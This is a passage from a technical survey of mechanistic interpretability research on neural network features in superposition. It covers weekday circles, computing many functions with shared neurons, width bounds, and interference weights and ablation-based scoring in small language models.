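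A circle suits calculations such as "two days after Saturday" because weekdays repeat, so adding days corresponds to moving around the circle. The paper's experiments indicate that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for such problems. The paper also describes the circles as representing time continuously, with early and late times of day shifting a weekday's position towards the neighboring days.

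Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between weekdays on the circle of weekday activations are meaningful. In Llama-3.1-8B, they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a constant speed. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, as if the model distinguished seven states instead of a continuous range. Changing the clock time in a sentence shifted the position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Sentences with a phrase such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size.

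Moving activations along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving them along a direction outside the circle, which separates early from late times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

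These findings are consistent with the circle but make its description less certain. If each weekday has a vector of length 1 in the plane, the two closest days, at 44 degrees, overlap by only 0.72. A decoder that multiplies by each day's direction and applies a threshold between 0.72 and 1 could identify the day, as long as only one is active. The same activations therefore fit either one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features in superposition. The arithmetic experiments favor treating the circle as a unit, because that calculation depends on the order of the days. In either case, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, with some features occupying planes instead of lines.

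### The strong feature hypothesis

There is much evidence that networks represent some properties as directions. The strong feature hypothesis goes much further, claiming that a network's entire computation consists of operations on such directions, each representing one property that people can understand. If this were true, a complete catalog of features would describe everything the network does, and one could in principle check a model for dangerous behavior by reading the catalog.

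One objection is that useful variables need not describe the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the data it processes. Researchers who judged features by the texts that activate them would probably call a similar variable in a network uninterpretable. This would contradict only the part of the hypothesis about human understanding, because the variable could still have its own direction.

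Another objection is that a system's behavior can depend on information that it does not store as a variable. The chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations, so it may choose one move over another because of the outcome of the whole search, without any single value that represents the reason. Language models do not have this kind of search built in, so the example shows only that a system can act on information for which it has no feature. Whether trained language models do this is an empirical question. A convincing counterexample would be a mechanism with a clear function that researchers could not express in terms of feature directions.

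Existing autoencoders do not rule out such mechanisms. Even the fully trained autoencoder left 15% of the variance in Gemma's activations unexplained. The unexplained part may contain features that a larger or better autoencoder would find, or structure that does not consist of separate directions, and the reconstruction score is the same in both cases.

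## Computing with features in superposition

A sparse autoencoder estimates which features a layer represents, but not how the network computed them. Most of the toy models discussed so far only had to reproduce their inputs, whereas a language model also has to compute new features from old ones. If one layer represents "the text is in French" and "the sentence mentions a dog", a later layer may need a feature for French sentences that mention a dog, which is active only when both of the others are.

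Such a step requires a nonlinear function, and a layer of m ReLU neurons has only m nonlinear units. Computation in superposition means using these m neurons to compute more than m nonlinear functions of sparse inputs.

### Absolute values with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each input feature. The inputs were sparse, as in the reconstruction experiment, but their values now ranged from −1 to 1. The network was

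$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1f),\qquad \hat y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h+b).$$

Two neurons can handle one feature exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training found this solution.

The researchers then used 100 features and 40 neurons, with each feature 20% less important than the one before. If features don't share neurons, 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were often active, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were active rarely enough, the neurons became polysemantic and the network represented more features than it had neurons. In between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron seems to have one meaning if a researcher looks only at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Researchers often observe the same thing in language models.

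In one of these networks, pairs of neurons jointly limited interference. One neuron in such a pair reads feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −½, so its activation is ReLU(2f<sub>1</sub> − ½f<sub>2</sub>). It writes to output 1 with weight ½ and to output 2 with weight 2.

- If only feature 2 is active, at −1, the activation is ½. The neuron correctly adds 1 to output 2 and wrongly adds ¼ to output 1.
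- If only feature 1 is active, at 1, the activation is 2. The neuron correctly adds 1 to output 1 but wrongly adds 4 to output 2.

The unequal weights put most of the interference on output 2, where the other neuron cancels it. Suppose that neuron computes ReLU(f<sub>1</sub>) and writes to output 2 with weight −5. When only feature 1 is active, at 1, output 2 receives 4 − 5 = −1, and the final ReLU turns this into the correct value, 0. But if both features are 1, the cancellation leaves output 2 at 0 instead of 1, even with a further neuron that adds ReLU(f<sub>2</sub>). This error is smaller than the error of 4 that the cancellation removes, and for rare features it occurs much less often because both must be active.

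These results led Elhage and colleagues to hypothesize that a trained network noisily simulates a larger, sparser one, like the network they imagined for their reconstruction experiment. In the absolute-value experiment, the inputs and outputs represent layers of this larger network, and the 40 neurons represent the layer a researcher would observe.

The experiment tests only part of this hypothesis. Taking an absolute value does not combine features, and the network has only one hidden layer, so noise cannot build up across layers. The loss does not measure how much the sharing helps, because changing p also changes the difficulty of the task.

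### Every pair of features in one layer

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a task that does combine features. The input consists of n on-off features, of which at most k are active, and the layer must compute the logical AND of every pair. They call this task universal AND. A single neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> − 1), but giving each pair its own neuron takes n(n − 1)/2 neurons. Their construction shares neurons instead:

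1. Connect each feature to each neuron with weight 1 with some small probability q, and leave the other weights at 0.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Its activation is then the number of active features it reads, minus 1, or 0 if it reads no active feature. It fires only when it reads at least two.
3. To find the AND of two features, average the activations of all the neurons that read both.

For example, suppose four neurons read both A and B. Two of them read no other features in the example, one also reads C, and one also reads D.

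| Active features | Activations of the four neurons | Average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1¼ | 1 |
| C, D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold at ½ gives the right answer in every row. The errors come from neurons that happen to read a third active feature, and averaging over more neurons reduces these errors.

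With 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and q = 0.05, there are 499,500 pairs of features, or about 50 per neuron. Two features share 25 neurons on average. A third feature connects to only one or two of these, so it typically shifts the reading by about 0.05. But some pairs share far fewer than 25 neurons, and their readings are less reliable. The proof therefore uses q = log²n/√m. A pair then shares about log⁴n neurons, so a pair with too few is very unlikely when n is large.

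For a fixed k, Hänni and colleagues show that a width of order log⁸n/ε² is enough to read every AND to within ε. This width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs but is still large for realistic n. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸n, with logarithms to base 2, is about 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> for a million features. Using one neuron per pair would take 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, so the guaranteed reduction is at most about 20-fold, before allowing for ε and the constants the formula omits.

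This result assumes that each feature reaches the layer through its own input. If the inputs are in superposition, each neuron adds up small interference errors from many features. The theorem for this case gives a width of about √n/ε², up to logarithmic factors (the abstract gives a more conservative n<sup>2/3</sup>). The layer still has fewer neurons than input features, and far fewer than the ANDs it computes.

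If the next layer uses these results, their errors can grow. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate AND layers with correction layers, which reduce the interference. They conclude that a network with width about n<sup>2/3</sup>k² and depth 2L can imitate a circuit with L layers of n logic gates, on almost all inputs that activate at most k gates per layer. Shi and colleagues note that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

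These results do not show that training would find such weights. Hänni and colleagues also prove that all the ANDs can be read from suitable random layers, so being able to read an AND from a trained network does not show that the network learned to compute it.

### Why computing takes more room than storing

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) compared the width needed to compute n features with the width needed to store them, which is only of order log n when the number of active features is fixed. They asked how wide a network must be if choosing its parameters can make it compute any task in a large family. One family consists of all ordered lists of n′ ANDs of pairs of inputs, and another consists of all permutations of n features.

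A counting argument gives the minimum width. There are n! rearrangements, and the network needs different parameters for each, so its parameters must contain at least log<sub>2</sub>(n!) bits, which is about n log n. A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight stores bits in proportion to m², so its width m must be at least of order √(n log n). For lists of ANDs, the minimum is of order √(n′ log n′).

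The table compares the minimum width needed to rearrange features with a number of dimensions that is enough to store them. The minimum width is calculated for an example with two m × m matrices and 8 bits per weight, ignoring biases. The storage figure uses random directions that overlap by at most ¼, which is small enough to identify two active features.

| Number of features | Dimensions sufficient to store them | Neurons necessary to allow every rearrangement |
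|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1,030 | about 1,075 |
| 1 trillion | about 1,920 | about 1.55 million |

The two requirements happen to be similar for a million features, but squaring that number roughly doubles the storage requirement and makes the computing requirement more than a thousand times larger.

The limit on width depends on several assumptions:

- The same architecture must handle every task in the family, and only its parameters may change.
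- The task specifies the order of the outputs. Without this condition, Adler and Shavit prove only weaker limits.
- The number of layers and the number of bits per weight stay fixed as the network grows.
- The network may make errors, but on less than half of a specified set of test inputs. For ANDs, each of these inputs activates one pair on the list. The restriction matters because a network that always outputs zero would be right on most pairs if the list were short.

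The limit on the total number of parameter bits needs no assumption about the activation function or about whether the inputs are in superposition.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit. When at most two inputs are active, a network with about √n′ log n′ neurons and a constant number of layers can compute any list of n′ ANDs exactly. For inputs that appear in few ANDs, the network uses "output channels", in which each AND gets its own random set of neurons and both of its inputs feed into that set. With a bias of −1, the set as a whole responds only when both inputs are active. Later steps average over the set and remove the small activations that overlapping sets produce. Inputs that appear in many ANDs would overload this scheme, so each gets one reusable set of neurons, as in universal AND. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of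 order k2<sup>k</sup> log n, so the construction is practical only for very sparse inputs.

The limit does not apply to Universal AND, in which about √n neurons compute roughly n²/2 ANDs. The task is always the same, so the parameters don't need to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. The limit also does not apply to any other single function with a short description, such as moving every feature one place along the list. It is informative about a language model only to the extent that the connections between the model's features are irregular. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes, which goes beyond what they prove for these families of tasks.

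They also report that later work found output channels in small networks trained by gradient descent. This is evidence that training can produce at least part of such a construction, though the task was again computing ANDs of sparse inputs.

### One hundred functions in fifty neurons

A series of three papers, all with Stefan Heimersheim as an author, investigated whether training leads a network to compute more functions than it has neurons. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to compute ReLU(f<sub>i</sub>) for each of 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1.

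In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built the original network to test parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into simpler parts. A fixed random matrix W<sub>E</sub> mapped each feature to a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. The 50 neurons read from this space and wrote back to it, and a residual connection added the original vector to their output. The target for each feature was f<sub>i</sub> + ReLU(f<sub>i</sub>), and training minimized the squared error.

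Braun and colleagues compared the trained network with a naive solution that gives 50 features one neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss, apparently because it computed all 100 functions with shared neurons. They suspected that its solution might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

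Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The 100 directions are not exactly perpendicular, and in 1,000 dimensions two random ones typically overlap by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore carries a little of each feature into the outputs of the others. Reading the residual vector back gives W<sub>E</sub><sup>⊤</sup>W<sub>E</sub>f instead of f, so to reach the target the neurons must contribute

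$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f)+Mf,\qquad M=I-W_E^{\top}W_E .$$

The term Mf, a linear mixture of the other features, was an unintended part of the task. The lower loss could have come from computing more ReLU functions or from this extra term.

In the naive solution, an ignored feature has a squared error of 0 when negative and ⅓ on average when positive, or ⅙ overall. Half of the features are ignored, so the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. Bhagat and colleagues trained an equivalent network without the residual connection, which let them choose M directly. With M = 0 and sparse inputs, the network no longer beat the naive loss. With random matrices M, the loss fell as the entries grew, until their size reached about 0.03, and then rose.

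The researchers also tested whether the mixing term had helped training find a shared solution that would work without it. They took a network trained with the term and continued training it with M = 0, and the loss immediately returned to the naive level. The directions that the neurons read and wrote also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace in which M has positive eigenvalues, as expected if M determined the solution.

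These experiments link the advantage to the mixing term but do not fully explain the trained network. Weights that the researchers built from M alone also gave a lower loss than the naive loss for a range of sizes of M, but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs, without error bars. Even so, the advantage disappears at M = 0, which is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

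*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removes the residual connection, which leaves no mixing term. Each feature is active with probability 0.02, so two are active on average. When trained with squared error, the network still computes half of the functions and ignores the rest. The paper then replaces squared error with the fourth power of the error. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of ½ under squared error, but as much as sixteen under the fourth power, so the new loss favors many small errors over a few large ones.

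The network trained this way computed all 100 functions about equally well. To measure how evenly the error was spread, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the features' squared errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. It was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with exponents from 2.5 to 8, and it hardly varied across ten training runs. The ratio would also be low if the network computed every function equally badly, so the size of the loss matters too. Measured by the fourth power, the naive solution's loss was about 28 times the trained network's.

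Each feature has a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 for the neurons in its set and −0.02 for the others. A positive feature value therefore activates the whole set and a negative value leaves it off, so the set computes a ReLU. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights.

To test whether the sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature to the neurons of another feature with a set of the same size. The other feature's output was then the largest in every pair they tested. They also replaced all the weights with a version that keeps the sets but has only three adjustable numbers: one input weight inside the sets, one outside them, and a scale for the output. The loss of this version was 1.13 times that of the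 trained network, or 1.12 times with new sets of five neurons arranged to overlap as little as possible.

The computation is approximate. When a single feature is active, its output rises by about 0.81 instead of 1 for each unit of input, and this lower slope reduces interference in the other outputs. The researchers could not fully explain the variation in the input weights. In a network ten times larger, the error was again spread fairly evenly, but they did not check whether its neurons formed the same kind of sets.

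The original network's lower loss is therefore no longer good evidence of computation in superposition. The later network is a convincing example of it in a small trained model. The choice of loss does not fully explain the difference, because the absolute-value network shared its neurons under squared error. That network had a ReLU on its outputs, which removes negative interference, and the 50-neuron networks did not. The lack of an output ReLU may be why the 50-neuron networks needed a different loss, but the three papers do not test this. It is also unclear which case is closer to a language model, which trains on cross-entropy and passes its features through many layers.

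## Why the weights connect unrelated features

The 50-neuron network was small enough for researchers to work out which neurons served which function. In a language model, they want to use the weights to learn which earlier features raise or lower which later ones. The stored weights connect neurons or dimensions, so researchers must first convert them into connections between features. The converted weights connect almost every feature to almost every other, including unrelated ones.

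### Virtual weights

Each layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream with one linear map and adds its output to the stream with another. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) multiplied one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights and called the products virtual weights. These describe how strongly the later layer picks up the earlier layer's output, even if many layers lie between them.

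Virtual weights between features work the same way. Suppose an earlier feature j adds f<sub>j</sub>w<sub>j</sub> to the stream, and a later feature i takes the inner product of the stream with a reading vector r<sub>i</sub>. Feature j then contributes f<sub>j</sub>⟨r<sub>i</sub>, w<sub>j</sub>⟩ to the reading of feature i, so the virtual weight from j to i is

$$U_{ij}=\langle r_i,w_j\rangle ,\qquad\text{or}\qquad U=RW .$$

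The rows of R are the reading vectors and the columns of W are the feature directions. For example, with w<sub>j</sub> = (0.6, 0.8) and r<sub>i</sub> = (1, 0.5), the virtual weight from feature j to feature i is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. This weight describes only the direct path, and feature j can also affect feature i through the nonlinear layers in between.

The residual stream is narrow for the amount of information it has to carry. Each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions 100 to 1, as do those in later layers.

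### A sparse circuit in too few dimensions

The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows. Because U = RW passes through m dimensions, its rank is at most m. For a circuit that copies each of n features to itself, the intended weights are the identity matrix, which has rank n. U therefore cannot equal the identity matrix if n is larger than m.

With the three colours in a plane, each read along its own direction, the virtual weights are

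$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's rows add up to zero, so its rank is 2. The circuit needs only the three ones on the diagonal, but placing the features in a plane adds six unintended weights of −½. A researcher can delete these six in the expanded matrix and get a perfect copying circuit, but no choice of directions in the plane would produce that circuit, because it has rank 3. Therefore, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, ablating a single virtual weight has no equivalent edit to the original parameters.

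The rank also sets a minimum for the sum of the squared unintended weights. Suppose every feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, so the diagonal of U adds up to n. For any matrix of rank at most m, the square of the diagonal sum is at most m times the sum of all squared entries. The squared entries therefore add up to at least n²/m, which leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the unintended weights. This is the same as the earlier limit on overlaps, but it holds for any choice of reading vectors, even if they differ from the directions the network uses to write the features.

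For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the squares of the unintended weights must add up to at least 90,000, but this total can be spread in different ways. A network could reach the minimum by dividing the features into 1,000 groups of ten, giving each group its own dimension and all ten features in it the same direction. It would then have 90,000 unintended weights of size 1 and the rest would be zero, but no decoder could tell the features in a group apart. Nearly perpendicular directions keep the features readable by spreading a similar total over 100 million pairs, so almost every pair gets a small connection.

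Some sparse matrices do have low rank. A matrix with a single intended connection, for instance, has rank 1. But once the feature directions are fixed, even this circuit is usually impossible. Its reading vector would have to be perpendicular to the directions of the other 9,999 features, and if those directions span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to them all.

### How often connected features meet

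Suppose 10,000 features have random directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and each is read along its own direction. A circuit that copies every feature needs 10,000 connections of size 1, one per feature. The other 99,990,000 ordered pairs of features are connected unintentionally, because their directions overlap. These overlaps have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and by the normal approximation about 157,000 of them exceed 0.1 in size, which is about 16 for each intended connection.

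Suppose that each feature is active independently with probability 0.002, so that 20 are active on average. Two given features are then active together only once in 250,000 inputs on average, even if the weights connect them. When a feature is active, there is only about a 3% chance that any of the 16 features with these stronger connections to it is also active.

A connection can also raise the reading of an absent feature when only the connection's source is active. A ReLU with a sufficiently negative bias removes a contribution of 0.1 completely, but a linear output, such as a language model's scores for possible next tokens, keeps it.

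In this example, the intended connections are easy to identify by their size, because the largest random overlap is typically about 0.18, far below 1. But intended connections in a real network vary in strength, and one with a strength of 0.1 would be hard to find among 157,000 unintended connections at least as strong.

### Intended weights in superposition

A short note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes the same problem in terms of the weights themselves. Suppose a larger, sparser network would use the intended weight T<sub>ab</sub> from feature b in one layer to feature a in the next. The actual network has to store all these weights in one smaller matrix. If w<sub>b</sub> and v<sub>a</sub> are the features' directions in the two layers, the matrix is

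$$M=\sum_{a,b}T_{ab}\,v_a w_b^{\top} ,$$

and the virtual weight from feature j to feature i becomes

$$v_i^{\top}Mw_j=\sum_{a,b}T_{ab}\,\langle v_i,v_a\rangle\,\langle w_b,w_j\rangle .$$

If all directions have length 1, the term with a = i and b = j gives the intended weight. The other terms come from other intended weights whose features overlap with features i and j. Olah calls this weight superposition.

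For example, suppose the only intended connection runs from "dog" to "pet", with weight 1. In the first layer, "HTTP request" overlaps with "dog" by 0.3, and in the second, "tax" overlaps with "pet" by 0.2. The matrix then also connects "HTTP request" to "pet" with weight 0.3, "dog" to "tax" with 0.2, and "HTTP request" to "tax" with 0.06. Interference is strongest in connections that share a feature with the intended one, because their weight is multiplied by one overlap instead of two.

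Olah suggested that interference between weights can sometimes help, whereas interference between features always seemed harmful. But in later word experiments by Prieto and colleagues, interference between correlated features also helped.

### The reconstruction network as a circuit

Unintended weights are easiest to study when the intended ones are known. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found such a case in the reconstruction network first used to demonstrate superposition. They describe their note as very preliminary.

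The network's output is ReLU(W<sup>⊤</sup>Wf + b). Olah and his co-authors interpret this formula as a layer that should copy each feature to itself but is compressed into m dimensions. Under this interpretation, the matrix U = W<sup>⊤</sup>W contains the observed virtual weights, and the identity matrix contains the intended ones. They call the weights that serve the circuit "real weights" and the noise that compression adds "interference weights".

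They trained networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active with probability p = 0.02, so two were active on average. Such a network has 10,000 virtual weights, but the circuit needs only 100. To see which weights mattered, they measured how ablating each one changed the loss. They stopped training early because the weights then looked more like those of real language models.

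Next they trained a second network with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the sampled data, and plotted each weight against its counterpart in the first network. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This makes sense if the task requires each feature to connect to itself, while chance determines which features overlap.

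Training for longer made the real weights match perfectly between the two networks. The interference weights became more structured but still did not match. In other fully trained networks with p = 0.25, the interference weights had the two values of a pentagon, 0.31 and −0.81. With p = 0.001, they formed no clean shape but stayed below a clear upper limit.

These features were independent, but Olah and colleagues also trained a network on two sets of 100 features that never occurred together. Each input had two active features, both from the same set. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Training can leave these large negative weights in place because the ReLU removes negative interference with absent features, and features from different sets are never present together.

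### Logit weights in a language model

The idea of interference weights came largely from the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. To find which tokens a feature promotes, the researchers multiplied its direction by the matrices between the neurons and the logits, approximating a rescaling step along the way. This gave one logit weight per token. Because the model had only one layer, a feature's effect on the logits was close to linear.

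One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Most of the feature's logit weights cluster around zero, but a much smaller cluster has much higher values. The smaller cluster corresponds to Arabic characters and tokens that encode parts of them. Features for Hebrew and for DNA sequences have a similar second cluster, which for DNA includes tokens such as "AGT".

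Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random seed and found a matching Arabic feature in it. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Their logit weights agreed less well, because most were in the central cluster, where the two models' weights were largely unrelated. The Arabic tokens had high weights in both models. The researchers suggested that the central weights would ideally be zero but that superposition prevents this. The reconstruction networks later reproduced the two clusters, and again only the real weights agreed between seeds.

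Ablation supports this reading of the small cluster. When the researchers removed the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, and the only tokens the feature had made less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share. The case for the central cluster is less direct, because the researchers removed whole features rather than individual logit weights. A weight that differs between two models could still be useful in each, for example by offsetting another feature's effect. The feature directions are also estimates from a sparse autoencoder, and any error in a direction adds noise to its logit weights. The toy network has neither problem, because its features are known and the researchers tested each weight separately.

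### When size does not separate the two kinds

A researcher could ignore the central cluster and keep the outliers for the Arabic feature, but not for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The base64 feature has a second cluster of tokens that are highly specific to base64, but the transition to the central cluster is gradual. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokens such as "fr", which occurs in base64 strings but is also a common abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the model to promote it only a little. Some real weights are therefore no larger than interference weights.

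Olah and colleagues built a second toy model to reproduce this overlap. Instead of copying its features, the network had to compute

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(Tf+v),$$

where T is a random matrix of intended weights and every entry of v is −0.1. Because T is not symmetric, the network used separate matrices to compress the features and to read them back:

$$h=W_{down}f,\qquad \hat y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{up}h+b).$$

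The observed virtual weights are now W<sub>up</sub>W<sub>down</sub>. The network had 128 features in 16 dimensions. They formed eight blocks of 16, with intended weights only inside the blocks. About a tenth of the weights in each block were non-zero, with random strengths between 0 and 1, so roughly 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights were intended.

After training, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so any size cutoff either keeps some interference or discards some real connections. The same note therefore compares several low-compute ways of ranking weights, including some based on how often features are active together.

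The researchers had to search for settings that produced this result. In many others, two training runs reached either the same solution or two sharply different ones, and neither outcome resembles the language-model data. They found no settings in which the overlap lasted until the end of training. Each feature was active on 30% of inputs, so about 38 were active at once, far more than in most experiments on superposition. The model is therefore evidence that weight superposition can produce the pattern seen in base64, but not that it usually does.

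### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues consider two main ways to make the idea precise. The first compares each weight with an ideal one:

$$U_{ij}=U_{ij}^{\text{ideal}}+U_{ij}^{\text{interference}} .$$

The ideal weights are those the features would have if they did not share dimensions. The experimenter knows these weights in a toy model, but to find them in a language model, researchers would have to write out the full matrix of virtual weights and train it without forcing it through m dimensions.

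The second definition uses the effect of ablation,

$$\Delta L_{ij}=L(U\text{ with }U_{ij}=0)-L(U) .$$

Under the second definition, a weight is real if removing it raises the loss by more than a small threshold, which was 0.0001 in the toy experiments. Any other weight is irrelevant or harmful and counts as an interference weight. Turner, Wu and Batson chose this definition when they looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. It classifies whole weights, whereas the first definition splits each weight into two parts.

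The definitions agree about a small, useless connection between unrelated features, but they can disagree in other cases:

| Connection | Ideal weight | Observed weight | Interference under the first definition | Effect of ablation on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | None, or it falls |
| Real connection weakened by compression | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | It rises |
| Useful connection the network never formed | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | None |

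Compression weakened real connections in the toy experiments, so under the first definition, even the most useful weight in a network can contain interference.

Correlated features create a further difficulty. In the earlier one-dimensional example, "December" and "Christmas" always occur together and have the same direction, so all four virtual weights are ½. If each feature should ideally be copied only to itself, all four weights are wrong by ½. But removing the connection from "December" to "Christmas" would halve the reading of "Christmas", so the connection is real under the second definition. There is also no reason in the data to prefer the ideal weights of 1 and 0, since any two weights that add up to 1 would reconstruct "Christmas" perfectly.

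The second definition can count weights as real when they only cancel each other. Suppose two features always occur together, and one adds 0.3 to an unrelated linear output while the other subtracts 0.3. Removing both connections changes nothing, but removing only one creates an error of 0.3, so both count as real when a researcher tests them one at a time. The result also depends on the inputs used to measure the loss, since a weight between features that never occur together in the training data may still have an effect on unusual inputs.

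Retraining the full matrix doesn't give a clear answer either. Olah and colleagues say that training the expanded model removes interference weights, but with several qualifications. The learned features often mix a few meanings, which slightly favors keeping some interference unless there is a small penalty on weights. If more than one matrix can change, training may use the extra capacity to alter the features themselves and create new superposition. Training may also add connections that the original network never had. To avoid some of these problems, they suggest keeping the observed weights fixed and learning only which ones to remove.

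Both definitions are impractical to apply to every weight in a large model. With ten million features in each of two layers, there are 10<sup>14</sup> virtual weights. The first definition requires storing and training all of them, and the second requires a separate ablation for each. Olah and colleagues therefore propose using the exact tests on small samples to check methods that need less computation.

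### Weights that serve two connections at once

Because the intended weights are sparse, compressed sensing might recover them as if they were feature values, but only if the stored weights are a linear function of the intended ones, as in the sum for M. In earlier work, Olah and colleagues assumed this linearity, but they later came to doubt it. Some parameter decomposition methods also relied on this assumption.

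Their counterexample has two features that a layer must each multiply by 2. The features share one dimension with the directions +1 and −1, so h = f<sub>1</sub> − f<sub>2</sub>. Multiplying h by 2 gives 2f<sub>1</sub> − 2f<sub>2</sub>, and a ReLU can then recover 2f<sub>1</sub> or 2f<sub>2</sub> if only one feature is active. A single weight of 2 is therefore enough to double either feature. The linear formula would add the two contributions to give 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4, twice the correct weight. In this case the stored weight is the maximum of the two intended weights, not their sum.

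The example also contains interference weights as large as the real ones. Each feature has a virtual weight of 2 to its own output and −2 to the other's. The ReLU removes the effect of the −2 when only one feature is active, but when both are active at the same strength, the −2 cancels the correct output. Removing the −2 virtual weight can therefore only help, even though the stored weight it comes from is essential.

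One could treat the shared weight as a single component of the network, since both features use it in the same way. This is less natural when the features' directions are not exactly opposite, because the features then only partly share weights and need different values. In the harder toy model, for example, the stored weights serve several intended connections to different degrees, so a simple sum or maximum may not describe them.

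## Which connections affect a language model's output

Researchers know which connections a toy network's task requires, but in a trained language model they have to remove connections and measure what changes. Turner, Wu and Batson did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a transformer small enough that they could write out every virtual weight.

### A small model written out in full

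The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The layer contains 1,024 ReLU neurons and four attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. One set of weights determines which tokens it copies from, and another determines what it copies. Turner and colleagues trained the model on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They left out the rescaling steps that most transformers have, so the connections between the model's nonlinear steps are fixed products of matrices.

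Neurons tend to be polysemantic, so the researchers replaced them with a transcoder. This is a sparse network much like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its features replace the layer's computation as well as its activations. Theirs had 4,096 features. The expanded model connects tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features and logits. With 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are 5,120 possible inputs and six families of virtual weights:

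| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit through one of the four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature through one of the four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Pair of inputs to the attention between them, in one of the four heads | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. Adding back the transcoder's error on each token makes the expanded model give the same output as the original. This error does not belong to any single weight, so the researchers left it out of their scores.

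### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The effectiveness of a weight is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, whether that effect is good or bad. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when researchers remove the weight, which is the same ablation measure as in the toy network. Harmful weights therefore have negative helpfulness. Both scores are in nats, the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms.

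Both have simple formulas for a weight u from a source to the logit of some token j. Let s be the source's activity. If the source is a token, s is 1 when that token is present and 0 otherwise, and if it is a feature, s is the feature's value. The weight adds su to the logit. Let P<sub>j</sub> be the probability the model gives to token j.

Effectiveness estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the outputs with and without the weight. For small changes, this divergence is half the variance of the change in the logits, with each logit weighted by its token's probability. The change here is su with probability P<sub>j</sub> and 0 otherwise, which gives

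$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,u^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2P_j(1-P_j)\big] .$$

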